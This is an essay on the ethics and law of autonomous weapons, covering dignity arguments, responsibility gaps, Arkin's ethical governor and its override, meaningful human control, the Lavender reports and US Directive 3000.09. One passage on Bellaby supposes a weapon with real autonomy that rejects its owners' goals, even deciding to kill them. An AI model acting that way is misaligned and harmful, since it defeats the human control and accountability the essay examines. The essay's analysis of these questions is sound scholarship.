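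Killing in war is not much like a trial. The law allows soldiers to shoot an enemy combatant because of his status, whatever he has done personally, and without a hearing. A gunner firing at a position several miles away may know nothing about the people there. Dean (2022), in *Lethal autonomous weapons systems, revulsion, and respect*, describes the standard reply that if dignity required someone to recognise each target's humanity, artillery and cruise missiles would violate it too. Supporters of the dignity view could accept this and condemn those weapons as well, but they would then be objecting to much of modern warfare.

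They could also say that the gunner at least understands that he is killing people and has to live with it. Heyns thought it important that someone bear this burden. But an officer who launches an autonomous weapon also understands that people will die, and may feel it just as deeply, though the officer knows less than the gunner about who will die and when.

Some philosophers base the objection on a supposed bargain between soldiers. In their view, each soldier gives up the right not to be attacked, but only by opponents who can understand the value of a human life. This would explain how a machine could wrong a soldier whom the law allows it to kill. But soldiers also accept the risk of being killed by mines, which can't understand anything, so it is doubtful that they have agreed to such a specific bargain.

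The dignity argument is more persuasive when it concerns mercy. A soldier in plain view of an enemy rifleman has some hope that the man will spare him, as Orwell spared the man holding up his trousers. A soldier under artillery fire already has no such hope. An autonomous drone therefore removes a chance of mercy if it replaces a rifleman, but probably not if it replaces a howitzer.

### Respect and revulsion

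Sparrow begins from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's idea that people must treat one another as persons even in war. For Nagel, whatever someone intentionally does to another person should express an attitude towards that person that they could recognise. Sparrow thinks the rule of distinction fits this idea well, because a soldier who asks whether someone is a combatant acknowledges that the person may have a right not to be attacked. If a machine makes this check instead, the relationship between persons seems to be missing.

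Sparrow then raises a difficulty for his own argument. If the robot is just a tool, the relationship is between the officer who launches it and the people it kills. A missile officer who fires at a set of coordinates doesn't know who is there, and when someone lays a mine, it isn't yet settled who will step on it. If respect is possible with these weapons, it should be possible with autonomous ones. Sparrow adds that the comparison may simply make people more uneasy about missiles and mines. He also notes that the more advocates praise a weapon's ability to make complex decisions, the harder it is to believe that it merely carries out an officer's intentions.

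Sparrow therefore turns to social convention. Mutilating an enemy's corpse doesn't make the dead man suffer, but it is a war crime because it expresses contempt for him. What counts as mutilation varies between societies, but the duty to respect the dead is more stable. Sparrow argues that most people already see sending a robot to kill as deeply disrespectful, so an army that does it shows disrespect. He thinks this is enough to justify seeking a ban.

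Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *Robots and Respect: A Response to Robert Sparrow*, call the difference between autonomous weapons and accepted ones "illusory". They suggest that if a commander is permitted to send soldiers, and autonomous weapons would probably kill fewer civilians, sending the weapons is consistent with respect. Both men had helped to write the argument about right reasons a year earlier, so they evidently think a machine's lack of reasons matters morally but does not express disrespect.

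Dean first questions whether the public feels the revulsion that Sparrow describes. Sparrow relied mainly on a 2013 survey in which 39 percent of respondents strongly opposed such weapons and 16 percent somewhat opposed them. The survey did not cover their reasons, and people might have been worried about unreliable technology. In a 2021 survey for Human Rights Watch, 61 percent were opposed, and about two-thirds of them said that allowing machines to kill would cross a moral line. That is about 40 percent of all respondents, a large minority but not "most people".

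Even if the revulsion were widespread, Dean thinks it would be a fairly weak reason. He imagines a nation whose religion teaches that copper contaminates the soul, and which asks its enemies not to use copper ammunition. If other ammunition worked equally well, the enemy would have some reason to agree, even without sharing the belief. But if copper ammunition would end the war sooner and with much less suffering, those benefits would outweigh that reason. Similarly, someone should break a custom against touching strangers with the left hand if he needs both hands to pull a woman from a burning car.

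Dean distinguishes two meanings of "respect". One is symbolic and involves following people's customs. The other, respect for persons, is more basic and also supports duties, such as preventing deaths, that often matter more than the custom. He concludes that revulsion gives armies some reason to avoid autonomous weapons, but that this reason does not obviously outweigh saving lives or self-defence.

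Without Nagel's idea about how people should treat one another, Sparrow's case for a ban depends largely on public opinion, which he admits may change as people become used to the weapons. He could object that the belief about robots is less arbitrary than the one about copper because it reflects Nagel's idea, which is sensible. But he turned to convention because the comparison with missiles had made that idea difficult to apply.

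### Do fewer deaths outweigh the wrong?

Arkin's argument is usually about what machines could do, but it also includes the moral claim that if autonomous weapons would obey the law of war better than soldiers, civilians will die because an army refuses to use them. Schieman explains in the philosophy journal *Existenz* that Arkin requires machines only to behave better than soldiers do now, and considers the mere possibility of such machines a sufficient reason to invest in them. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) argues more cautiously that there are strong moral reasons to continue the research and not to ban the weapons now, but it does not claim that using them would be right all things considered.

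Sparrow replies that an improvement is not enough. An army could not excuse deliberately or negligently killing two civilians for every ten combatants by pointing out that other armies kill three. He thinks Arkin's argument works only for people who care only about the number of civilian deaths. Sparrow's reply is a good answer to anyone who wants to deploy a weapon that will predictably break the law. It is weaker against a weapon that breaks no law, because any civilians that weapon kills are incidental victims of proportionate attacks, and the law of war allows soldiers to cause such deaths too.

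Some defenders appeal to the wishes of civilians. Sparrow discusses a claim that people in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred American drone strikes to operations by the Pakistani army, which were far more destructive. He answers that nobody consents freely when the alternative is a worse threat. He is right, so their preference does not justify the attack. But if an attack is going to happen anyway, their preference is still a good reason to choose one method over another.

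The number of lives saved also doesn't show who dies. Suppose soldiers would kill 30 of a town's 10,000 residents in an attack and a machine would kill 20. The machine saves ten lives, but some of its 20 victims might be people the soldiers would have spared. *Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2015) defends autonomous weapons without adding up lives like this. Such a defence could be based on each resident's risk before the attack. If the machine lowers everyone's risk from 3 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, every resident has a reason to prefer it. If it lowers the average risk but makes one group much more likely to die, perhaps because their work tools resemble weapons, that group has a fair complaint.

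Kahn asks how to weigh the lives of civilians against the dignity of the combatants a machine kills. His article and Dean's both appear in *Ethical challenges in AI-enhanced military operations*, a collection edited by Lucas, Syse and colleagues (2023). Kahn imagines an officer in a just war who needs to capture an important position. The only soldiers available would probably attack civilians, but an advanced autonomous weapon would reliably spare them. Kahn thinks the officer may use the weapon, and must use it if taking the position would also prevent atrocities. In his last version, well-behaved soldiers are also available, but the weapon is even better at sparing civilians. He concludes that the officer must still use the weapon unless there is some other reason not to.

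Kahn takes the charge of contempt seriously. Few people would mind sending a robot into a derelict building to kill vermin that carry a deadly disease, so sending one to kill human beings may seem to treat them like vermin. He accepts this for the sake of argument, but he distinguishes basic dignity, which he gives almost absolute priority, from less basic kinds. Torture, rape and slavery violate basic dignity because they damage a person's ability to direct his own life. Kahn thinks that exposing civilians to avoidable danger probably violates their basic dignity too, but that contempt for combatants does not violate theirs.

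This is convincing where a machine would save many civilians, especially since the enemy soldiers would die either way. The near-absolute priority is harder to accept. It seems to imply that an officer should use a weapon that saves one extra civilian even if it kills thousands of soldiers in a way that treats them as vermin. Kahn admits that his distinction needs more work. Overall, he holds that armies may use such weapons in some cases and must in others, so concern for dignity is a reason to develop them. He also wrote in 2022 that such weapons would outperform well-trained, conscientious soldiers in few settings, if any.

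### Bellaby's dilemma

In *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, Ross Bellaby (2021), a lecturer in politics at the University of Sheffield, distinguishes a machine that acts autonomously from one that has autonomy. A machine acts autonomously if it chooses its actions without supervision but within limits set by its program. It has autonomy only if it can also examine its own principles and reject them. Bellaby argues that an army faces an ethical problem whichever kind it builds.

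A machine that only acts autonomously cannot take responsibility for a death, so responsibility stays with the people who programmed and deployed it. Training makes the machine's choices harder for them to foresee, but Bellaby thinks they remain fully responsible and must accept blame, and perhaps punishment, for decisions they could neither predict nor stop. Other philosophers conclude that nobody would be responsible, which they call a responsibility gap.

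A machine with autonomy could perhaps take responsibility itself, but it might disagree with its owners. Bellaby points out that it would have no natural loyalty to one side. If it valued all lives equally, it might decide that killing its owners would cause the least harm, or that hunger and climate change were more urgent than the war. He concludes that such a machine would be too unpredictable to use as a weapon.

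The problem also arises for weapons without autonomy, so it is partly a matter of degree. Commanders already answer for shells that fall short, even though they can know how often this happens but not which shells will do it. If tests showed as reliably how often an autonomous weapon goes wrong, it might be fair to hold its commander responsible for using it. But the tests would have to resemble the battle, and an enemy will try to create conditions that the tests did not cover.

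Bellaby may also exaggerate how unpredictable an autonomous mind would be. Armies rely on soldiers even though soldiers can reflect on their orders and refuse them. The ability to question a principle does not make someone likely to abandon it. But armies know from long experience how soldiers behave, and they would have no such experience with a new kind of mind.

The dilemma also makes the argument about right reasons harder to answer. Engineers could answer it only with a machine that understood why a killing was justified and acted for that reason. Such a machine might sometimes judge a killing unjustified and refuse to carry it out. A commander might consider that refusal a fault, although people value the same willingness to refuse in a good soldier. If the machine could direct its own life, it would also be unclear whether an army had any right to send it to war.

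### What would change people's minds

Evidence would affect Arkin's argument the most. The argument would fail if autonomous weapons never came to outperform well-led soldiers. It could also fail if they did, because robotic weapons may, as Sparrow warns, make war more likely by reducing the risk to the side that uses them. If a weapon killed a third fewer civilians in each war but made wars 50 percent more frequent, total civilian deaths would stay the same. Sparrow notes that this objection also applies to remotely piloted weapons, so it is not specific to autonomous ones.

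If machines judged unfamiliar moral cases well, that should persuade people who think moral judgement cannot be codified. It would not persuade someone who thinks a killer must have the right reasons, because a machine could give perfect answers without having any reasons. To change their mind, that person would need a convincing account of how a machine can have reasons, or would have to decide that motives affect only how we judge the killer. Purves and colleagues would also accept the weapons if they saved enough lives.

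Heyns and Asaro object to who makes the decision, so no record of safe performance would satisfy them. They could more easily accept a decision-support system, provided the person using it really decides. Sparrow's appeal to convention would be much weaker if surveys showed that people no longer found the weapons repugnant. The most relevant people to survey would be the soldiers and civilians whom the weapons might kill.

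Kahn and Dean would have to change their view of what matters most. Kahn's conclusion would not follow if contempt for enemy soldiers violated their basic dignity. Dean would need a reason to think that the revulsion reflects more than custom.

### Weapons aimed only at objects

These objections mostly do not apply to a weapon that shoots down incoming missiles. A missile has no dignity or life that anyone needs to consider before destroying it. The argument about right reasons concerns decisions about life and death, so it does not cover a machine that destroys an empty drone either.

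Tanks, warships and most aircraft have people inside them. Even if a weapon can identify these targets reliably where there are few civilians, its reliability addresses only the worry about mistakes. A weapon that recognises a tank by its shape and engine heat still kills the crew, and it has no more reason to kill them than it would have to kill infantry. If anything, its target profile describes the crew less than an infantry profile would describe soldiers, because it contains nothing about people.

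Someone who objects to machines choosing human victims could treat tanks differently because soldiers already attack them with missiles and mines, usually without seeing anyone inside. An autonomous weapon therefore takes away little human judgement or chance of mercy. They could also say that a person chose to attack tanks and that the crew accepted the danger of riding in one, but this is a weaker reason because an army could say the same about enemy infantry.

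An attack on an unoccupied object can also kill people nearby. The drone that struck Zaporizhzhia was probably searching for propane tanks, and it killed three civilians. Nagel's principle concerns what people do to others intentionally, so it applies less directly to deaths that nobody intended. But Sparrow extends it to bystanders, because an attacker who weighs the danger to them is also treating them as persons. On that view, before the drone dives, a person has to consider who might be near the tanks.

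## Who is responsible for a wrongful killing, and does human supervision settle it?

If a Russian pilot had deliberately steered the Zaporizhzhia drone into the three civilians it killed, a prosecutor would know whom to charge. Since the drone apparently chose its own aim point, the prosecutor would have to consider the people who trained its software, the operators who sent it into a city, and their commanders. Some philosophers think that with more advanced weapons, it could turn out that nobody is responsible. Andreas Matthias, writing about machines that learn, called this problem the responsibility gap in 2004. *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva, 2024) describes such gaps more generally as cases where people feel that someone bears more responsibility than the leading theories can assign to anyone.

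### Sparrow's argument by elimination

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. The aircraft attacks with full knowledge of the situation and for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many military resources, and not because of a malfunction. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, so Sparrow asks who should be tried when an AI does it.

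The programmers would deserve blame if they were negligent. But if they warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, the army accepted that risk. A system that learns from experience may also act in ways its programmers didn't intend and couldn't predict. Sparrow argues that blaming them for those actions would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

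Sparrow accepts that a commander who launches a merely unpredictable weapon takes a risk, like an officer who fires artillery knowing that some shells will land off target. But a shell does not choose where to land, and the more a weapon really chooses its own targets, the less the commander's orders determine what it does and the less fair it is to punish him for it.

Blaming the machine would make sense only if people could punish it, and Sparrow thinks punishment requires suffering. An army could scrap the machine, but this would mean little to a victim's family if it felt nothing. If it could suffer as a person does, the army would owe it the same concern as a human soldier, and sending it to war in a soldier's place would no longer spare anyone.

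Sparrow holds that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be responsible for its deaths. He considers this the minimum respect owed to the enemy, whose relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. He concludes that using autonomous weapons would be wrong. An army could declare the commander responsible, but it would then risk punishing officers for things they could not control.

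### How wide is the gap?

The argument covers only a narrow range of machines. Champagne and Tonkens (2013) point out in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* that it applies only if the machine is sophisticated enough to choose its own goals but unable to feel pleasure or pain. The Harpy does not choose its goals, and the Zaporizhzhia drone probably didn't either. Sparrow himself wrote that the weapons of 2007 were still comparable to other long-range weapons that may go astray.

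Simpler weapons can raise a similar problem, however. In *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS*, Oimann (2023) says responsibility is easy to assign when a programmer sets a weapon to target civilians or an operator uses it for an unlawful attack, but hard to assign when a weapon causes harm although nobody acted intentionally or carelessly. Software that learns from images could cause such harm without having any goals of its own.

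Sparrow supports his argument with the example of child soldiers, who make choices but cannot fully answer for them. Simpson and Müller think the example leads to the opposite conclusion. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in central Africa and made them fight, and Kony is plainly responsible for the people they killed. It is negligent to give a dangerous task to a person or machine that isn't competent to do it. This reply is strong when an army has reason to doubt its weapon, but weaker when careful testing has given the army good reason to trust it.

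For well-tested systems, Simpson and Müller use a tolerance level, the degree of reliability a system must meet. Engineers may reasonably build a bridge that a once-in-300-years flood would destroy, because a stronger one would cost too much. If the flood comes, nobody is to blame for the deaths. A company whose malaria drug makes an acceptably small number of patients hallucinate is responsible for the hallucinations, since it knew the risk, but it is not blameworthy. In the same way, an army could be responsible for a rare wrongful strike without anyone deserving punishment. Much then depends on who sets the acceptable rate of wrongful strikes, because civilians living under the drones cannot refuse the risk the way patients can refuse the drug.

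### Moral, criminal and civil responsibility

Other replies to Sparrow offer someone who can answer for the killing, but they concern different kinds of responsibility.

| Proposal | Who answers | Kind of responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Command responsibility | An officer who failed to prevent or punish crimes | Criminal |
| State responsibility | The state whose forces used the weapon | Reparation between states, closest to civil |
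| Strict liability | A manufacturer or state, without proof of fault | Usually civil |
| Acceptance in advance | A senior officer or politician who volunteers | Moral |
| Shared responsibility | People throughout the chain of command | Mainly moral |

Command responsibility comes from the trials of military leaders whose troops committed atrocities. Under the International Criminal Court's version, reproduced in Public.Law's *Rome Statute*, a commander is guilty if forces under his effective control committed crimes, he knew or should have known about them, and he failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures against them.

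Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, argues that this doctrine does not fit autonomous weapons. To decide whether a commander had effective control, judges consider factors such as the power to discipline and promote. Some lawyers reply that a commander can withdraw an autonomous weapon or restrict where it operates, but this is true of every weapon. The doctrine also requires a subordinate to have committed a complete crime, including a guilty state of mind, which a machine does not have. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) adds that commanders often lack the technical knowledge to anticipate what a weapon will do, so it is hard to prove that they should have known. An army could reduce this problem by forbidding officers to launch weapons they do not understand.

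An officer who deliberately uses an autonomous weapon to kill civilians commits a crime, so no special doctrine is needed to hold him responsible. Carelessness is harder to prosecute because the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge. An officer who carelessly sends a weapon into a crowded market may be morally guilty and still not be convicted by the court.

A state can be responsible for a wrongful killing even if no individual is found guilty. Under a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, a state that is party to a conflict is responsible for everything its armed forces do, and may have to pay compensation for violations. Victims may still struggle to collect it. In 2012 the International Court of Justice ruled that Italian courts could not hear claims against Germany for Second World War crimes, because states are generally immune from such suits. The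 law professor Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts", which would make states pay for serious violations by autonomous weapons even if nobody had committed a crime.

Oimann objects that compensation settles who pays but not who deserves blame. People who have lost a relative often want to see someone punished, and a payment doesn't satisfy that wish. How much weight the wish deserves is an old dispute, which Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, trace partly to disagreement over how much attitudes such as resentment should matter in a theory of responsibility. A public inquiry alongside a payment would at least give families an explanation, which is part of what Sparrow thinks they are owed.

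Champagne and Tonkens suggest that a senior officer or politician could sign a "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do. In return, that person would enjoy the prestige of the office. Consent makes this fairer than choosing a scapegoat, and a general who expected punishment would probably insist on thorough testing. But if he took every precaution and a weapon still killed the wrong people, he would not deserve the blame, and a criminal court could not convict him merely because he had agreed to accept it.

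Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, would look for responsibility throughout the military chain of command. This suits armies, where one group plans an attack, another approves it and another carries it out. But each person may feel that their share is negligible. Oimann answers that there is no fixed quantity of responsibility to divide, so one person's share does not shrink when more people are involved.

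### Arkin's responsibility advisor

Arkin agrees with Sparrow that someone must answer for a weapon, but thinks an army can settle who it is before the mission. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, describe a "responsibility advisor", software that briefs the operator and then passes the mission's rules to the ethical governor, which blocks attacks that break them. In the prototype, the operator goes through five steps:

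1. He enters his name, military identity number and the date of his latest training, which the software checks.
2. He chooses a mission from a list that a commander has approved.
3. He reads and accepts, one at a time, the rules that require the robot to attack. News stories illustrate the ethical problems each rule can raise.
4. He reads and accepts any prohibitions that have changed since his training.
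5. He types his name to accept responsibility for the mission.

The explanations are supposed to show how the robot establishes military necessity, identifies combatants and decides on a proportionate response. The people who write the rules and those who code them also take responsibility for their own work. The design prevents the robot from changing the rules through learning during a mission, so the operator knows which rules he has accepted.

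Champagne and Tonkens object that this design avoids Sparrow's problem by removing the freedom that caused it. They are right, but an army that wanted someone to be responsible for what its weapons do would have good reason to build them this way.

The larger weakness is that an operator can tick a box without thinking. In the published test, an experimenter played a new user in two scenarios. One was based on a video in which a helicopter pilot shoots three men, wounding one, and is then ordered to kill the wounded man. The advisor displayed the relevant rules in both, but the test did not examine whether reading them would change anyone's behaviour.

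### What happens to the rules when people can override them?

If the governor blocks an attack, the advisor lists each prohibition the attack would violate and explains why it applies. The operator can ask for more detail, including the text of the law. To fire anyway, he must acknowledge each violation, and a second person, ideally his immediate superior, must send a separate authorisation. The software then notifies military lawyers and international authorities. One person can stop an attack without giving an explanation.

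The design combines the two decisions with a logical operation called exclusive or:

Permission to fire = G ⊕ O

G is true if the governor permits the attack, and O is true if someone overrides the governor. The system may fire when exactly one of them is true, so an override reverses the governor's decision. This could be dangerous, because an operator who used the override to stop an attack just as the governor withdrew its permission would authorize the attack instead. The requirement for a second person should prevent this, but only if the software rechecks whether the override would permit or stop the attack. A separate stop command that always takes priority would be safer.

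The override also weakens Arkin's argument that robots could obey the law better than soldiers do, because two people can agree to set the rules aside, and both may be angry about the same loss. Many of the American troops surveyed in Iraq would not commit to reporting a comrade for harming a civilian, so requiring approval from a second member of the same unit is a limited safeguard. Arkin told Communications of the ACM that he hoped the message to military lawyers would discourage illegal attacks. However, the lawyers would review the attack only after it happened.

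Arkin and colleagues take the case for an override from Walzer, who thinks leaders may break the laws of war when they face an "imminent catastrophe". The law has no such general exception, so anyone who used the override might still be committing a crime. Arkin and colleagues do not recommend using the override and say it may be wise to leave it out, so that the robot can err only by holding fire.

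A more ordinary reason to want an override is that the governor's information may be wrong. Its map might show a hospital that closed years ago. A designer could let people correct the map without letting them switch off the rule that protects hospitals. An officer could still lie about the hospital, but there would be a record of who made the false statement.

The override is dangerous and means the rules are no longer inviolable, but it makes responsibility clearer. Arkin and colleagues say that once people use it, the robot is no longer acting autonomously and they must accept full responsibility for what it does.

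### Meaningful human control

Many states and campaigners would rather keep people in charge than rely on a machine's coded ethics. They call for meaningful human control, a phrase that the non-profit Article 36 put forward in 2013. The United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment". States have not agreed on what meaningful human control requires, but a careful definition would be that a person has it over an attack only if that person

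- knows enough about the weapon, the target and the surroundings to judge whether the attack is lawful;
- has enough time to make that judgement; and
- can prevent or stop the attack.

An officer who has a stop button but cannot see the target meets only the last condition. Someone watching the attack on live video may know what is happening but have no way to stop it.

With an autonomous weapon, a person may have to meet these conditions before launch. *Command Responsibility* (2021) proposes a version for commanders, under which the weapon's design should let them understand what it can and cannot do, limit at least where and how long it operates, and investigate effectively if it does something unexpected. The limits matter because a commander's knowledge goes out of date. An officer who has just checked a stretch of open sea may know enough to release a weapon there for an hour, but not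 to release one over a town for a day. A commander would find it hard to investigate a drone that sends nothing back and destroys itself.

Sparrow doubted that human approval would last. He predicted that battles would become too fast for people, that enemies would attack the radio links, and that armies that required approval would lose to armies that did not. The spread of last-mile autonomy in Ukraine partly supports him, although an operator still designates the target.

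### Do people really check what a machine tells them?

Sparrow also noticed that a person can make the final decision and still depend on a machine. He describes a fighter pilot whose computer turns radar data into icons marked as friend or foe. If the pilot has seconds to act and the icon is wrong, it is unclear how far he is to blame. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* distinguishes software that helps people see the battlefield from software that suggests what to do. This difference can be small, as in Sparrow's example, where an icon marked "foe" also suggests attacking.

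Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for excessive reliance on a machine's advice. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight task, half of them with a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed about 41 percent of the events it failed to report, compared with 3 percent for students without it. When the aid gave wrong advice, the students who had it followed the advice about 65 percent of the time, even though the gauges showed it was wrong.

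Experience with AI may help officers choosing targets judge its advice better than students in a laboratory do. In 2024 Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft with advice from a person or an AI system. People who knew least about AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those who knew a little trusted it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew more. A short introduction to a new system could therefore lead officers to trust it too much.

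Holding people responsible can also help. In a follow-up study by Skitka and colleagues in 2000, students who were told they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of this kind. This somewhat supports Arkin's idea of making operators accept responsibility beforehand. But the students had time to look at the gauges, and an officer who has to approve a target in seconds may not have time to check anything.

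### Lavender

The most detailed public account of hurried approval is an April 2024 investigation by the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call into Lavender, a decision-support system Israel used in the Gaza war. People approve Lavender's targets and other people carry out the strikes, so it is not an autonomous weapon. The investigation was based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, who said that early in the war Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants.

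According to the investigation, the army checked a sample by hand, found that about 10 percent of the identifications were wrong, and approved the system for wide use. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". The main check was whether the target was a man, since the armed groups had no women in their ranks. Officers said that in the first weeks the army allowed strikes that would kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant.

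The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender a database and said the entries were not a list of people its forces could attack. It also said that its analysts had to verify independently that each target met the legal definition and the army's own restrictions, and that its procedures required a separate proportionality assessment for each strike.

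The officers were anonymous, and outsiders cannot check their figures without the army's records. The Guardian found a recording from 2023 in which an Israeli intelligence officer described using machine learning to find new suspects from data about known ones, which casts doubt on part of the denial. He also said that people made the decisions. The two accounts may not entirely contradict each other, since an army can formally require independent checks that its officers, under pressure to produce targets, barely carry out.

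If the officers' figures are right, one person could have reviewed all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. With an error rate of 10 percent, about 3,700 of those people would have been wrongly marked. Confirming that a target was male would have caught the women marked by mistake but none of the men. The reviewers had the power to refuse a target, but they lacked the time and apparently much of the knowledge that meaningful control requires.

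People accepted the error rate, set the limits on civilian deaths and decided how much checking was enough, so this would not be a responsibility gap of the kind Sparrow describes. On the officers' account, those who made these policies would bear more of the responsibility than a reviewer who had 20 seconds to check.

### When does approval add judgement?

The person who releases a weapon is not always the one who exercises judgement. Oimann summarises research by Merel Ekelhof on how an F-16 attacks a military base with GPS-guided bombs. Other staff plan the attack and validate the target before take-off. The pilot flies to the right area, enters the coordinates and releases the bomb, and does not need to see the target. The pilot adds little judgement, but others may already have judged the attack carefully. Careful planning and target validation before launch could also provide the judgement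 for an autonomous weapon's attack, as long as the situation does not change before it strikes.

A reviewer adds judgement if he looks at evidence the software did not use, has time to weigh it, and can say no without harming his career. If he sees only the software's conclusion, he has no basis for disagreeing with it. His signature may then do harm by giving investigators someone to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

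Reviewers may approve nearly every proposed target because the proposals are good or because they have stopped thinking about them. An army could find out which in an exercise by secretly adding false targets to the list, such as people it knows to be civilians, and counting how many the reviewers reject. If they approve nearly all of the false targets, they are signing without checking.

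## What do military policies and AI suppliers' terms require?

American policy does not require the armed forces to test their reviewers in this way. The main policy on autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), replaced a 2012 version. It sets out how officials must develop, test and approve these weapons but does not ban any type.

### What Directive 3000.09 covers

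The directive separates autonomous weapons from semi-autonomous ones, which are meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected. The operator may select a specific group of targets, but a type of target does not count as a specific group. A drone ordered to attack any tank of a certain model is therefore autonomous.

Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous depends partly on how people intend to use it. A homing missile qualifies if its users' tactics make it likely that the seeker, once switched on, will find only the chosen target. Commanders who later want to use a semi-autonomous weapon autonomously generally need new approval.

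The directive does not cover mines, cyber weapons or software that is not part of a weapon system. This seems to exclude a stand-alone targeting database like Lavender, although such software can influence thousands of strikes. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the whole kill chain, from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. That could bring targeting software under the directive.

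### The senior review

The Pentagon requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three to approve it again before troops use it. The Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the head of research for the first and the head of acquisition for the second.

Before development, the officials check that the design

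- allows commanders and operators to exercise appropriate human judgement;
- keeps each attack within the time and area the commander intends, or else stops it or asks the operator; and
- takes account of risks to people and objects that are not targets.

They also need a preliminary legal review. Before the weapon enters service, they check that it has passed realistic tests, that operators understand its controls and can switch its functions off, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. They then need a full legal review.

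Four kinds of weapon are exempt:

- semi-autonomous weapons that nobody intends to use autonomously;
- supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, by firing at equipment;
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, also by firing at equipment; and
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment.

A weapon that selects people as targets is not exempt from the review, but it can pass it. A supervised gun that defends a ship might fire at a crewed aircraft without having gone through the review, because the aircraft counts as equipment even with people inside.

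The deputy defence secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The directive does not define urgency or set a time limit, but its separate requirements on testing and human judgement still apply under a waiver.

CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* calls the review "incredibly rigorous". Outsiders cannot easily check this, because the Pentagon would not comment on the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Without knowing how many weapons officials have considered and how many they have rejected, outsiders cannot tell whether the review stops bad designs or approves nearly everything.

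### Must a person be in the loop?

Directive 3000.09 requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person in the loop. CSIS made this point about the 2012 version, and the phrase "human in the loop" appears in neither that version nor the 2023 one.

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate" human judgement over the use of force but does not define "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service explains that this judgement can consist of deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, without controlling it manually. An officer who releases a drone to hunt tanks in a chosen area for an hour could meet this standard without seeing any of the tanks.

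The standard is also a rule about design, so a weapon with a clear display and a stop button could comply even if its operator were too busy to look at the display. A separate paragraph requires the people who use the weapon to take appropriate care and follow the law of war and their rules of engagement, but does not require them to approve each target.

Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for repeating the phrase from 2012 without clarifying it. One practical argument for a flexible standard is that a gun with seconds to stop a missile cannot wait for the kind of approval that would be reasonable for a drone searching a town. But a reviewer who thinks a design leaves too little to human judgement has no definition to cite against it.

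### How much testing is enough?

The directive requires realistic tests against enemies who adapt, and testers must look for unexpected behaviour. After the weapon enters service, the Pentagon must monitor it and retest it when its software or surroundings change significantly.

None of these requirements includes a numerical threshold. The directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, and it expressly rules out reaching the lowest possible risk by never engaging targets. That is sensible for an army, but a developer cannot tell from the directive whether one unlawful strike in 1,000 would be acceptable. It leaves officials to set minimum thresholds elsewhere.

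The directive treats ethics in the same way. The use of AI in weapons must be consistent with the Pentagon's five AI principles. The directive assigns two offices to write "concrete, testable requirements" for those principles but contains none itself. DARPA's ASIMOV programme is partly an attempt to find out what those requirements could be.

### The order to revise it

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon on 5 June to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The Pentagon does not appear to have announced a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is still the latest publicly known version.

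The memorandum directs agencies to adopt AI faster and remove unnecessary barriers. It also requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and take corrective action as needed. A commander who learned of a wrongful strike from a report and then grounded the drones would arguably meet that definition, even though the action would come too late to protect the victims.

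The White House also accuses rivals of using military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", but doesn't specify how much oversight American weapons need. A week later Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the danger of a rapid rewrite. He asked how Hegseth would limit the risks if the new version shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement.

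Congress could make some of these rules harder to change by putting them into law. The Institute for Law & AI notes that drafts of the defence bill for fiscal year 2027 contain provisions on autonomous weapons policy.

### The April targeting doctrine

The Pentagon had already revised its targeting doctrine, which describes how American forces decide what to attack. It approved the new edition in April 2026 without announcing it. Bloomberg reviewed a copy and reported on it in June, in a story that NDTV republished.

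The doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a person starting each action. It foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", an arrangement known as human on the loop, and says that the speed of future wars may require "completely autonomous systems". It also warns that relying on AI alone creates serious moral and legal dilemmas. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not provide them.

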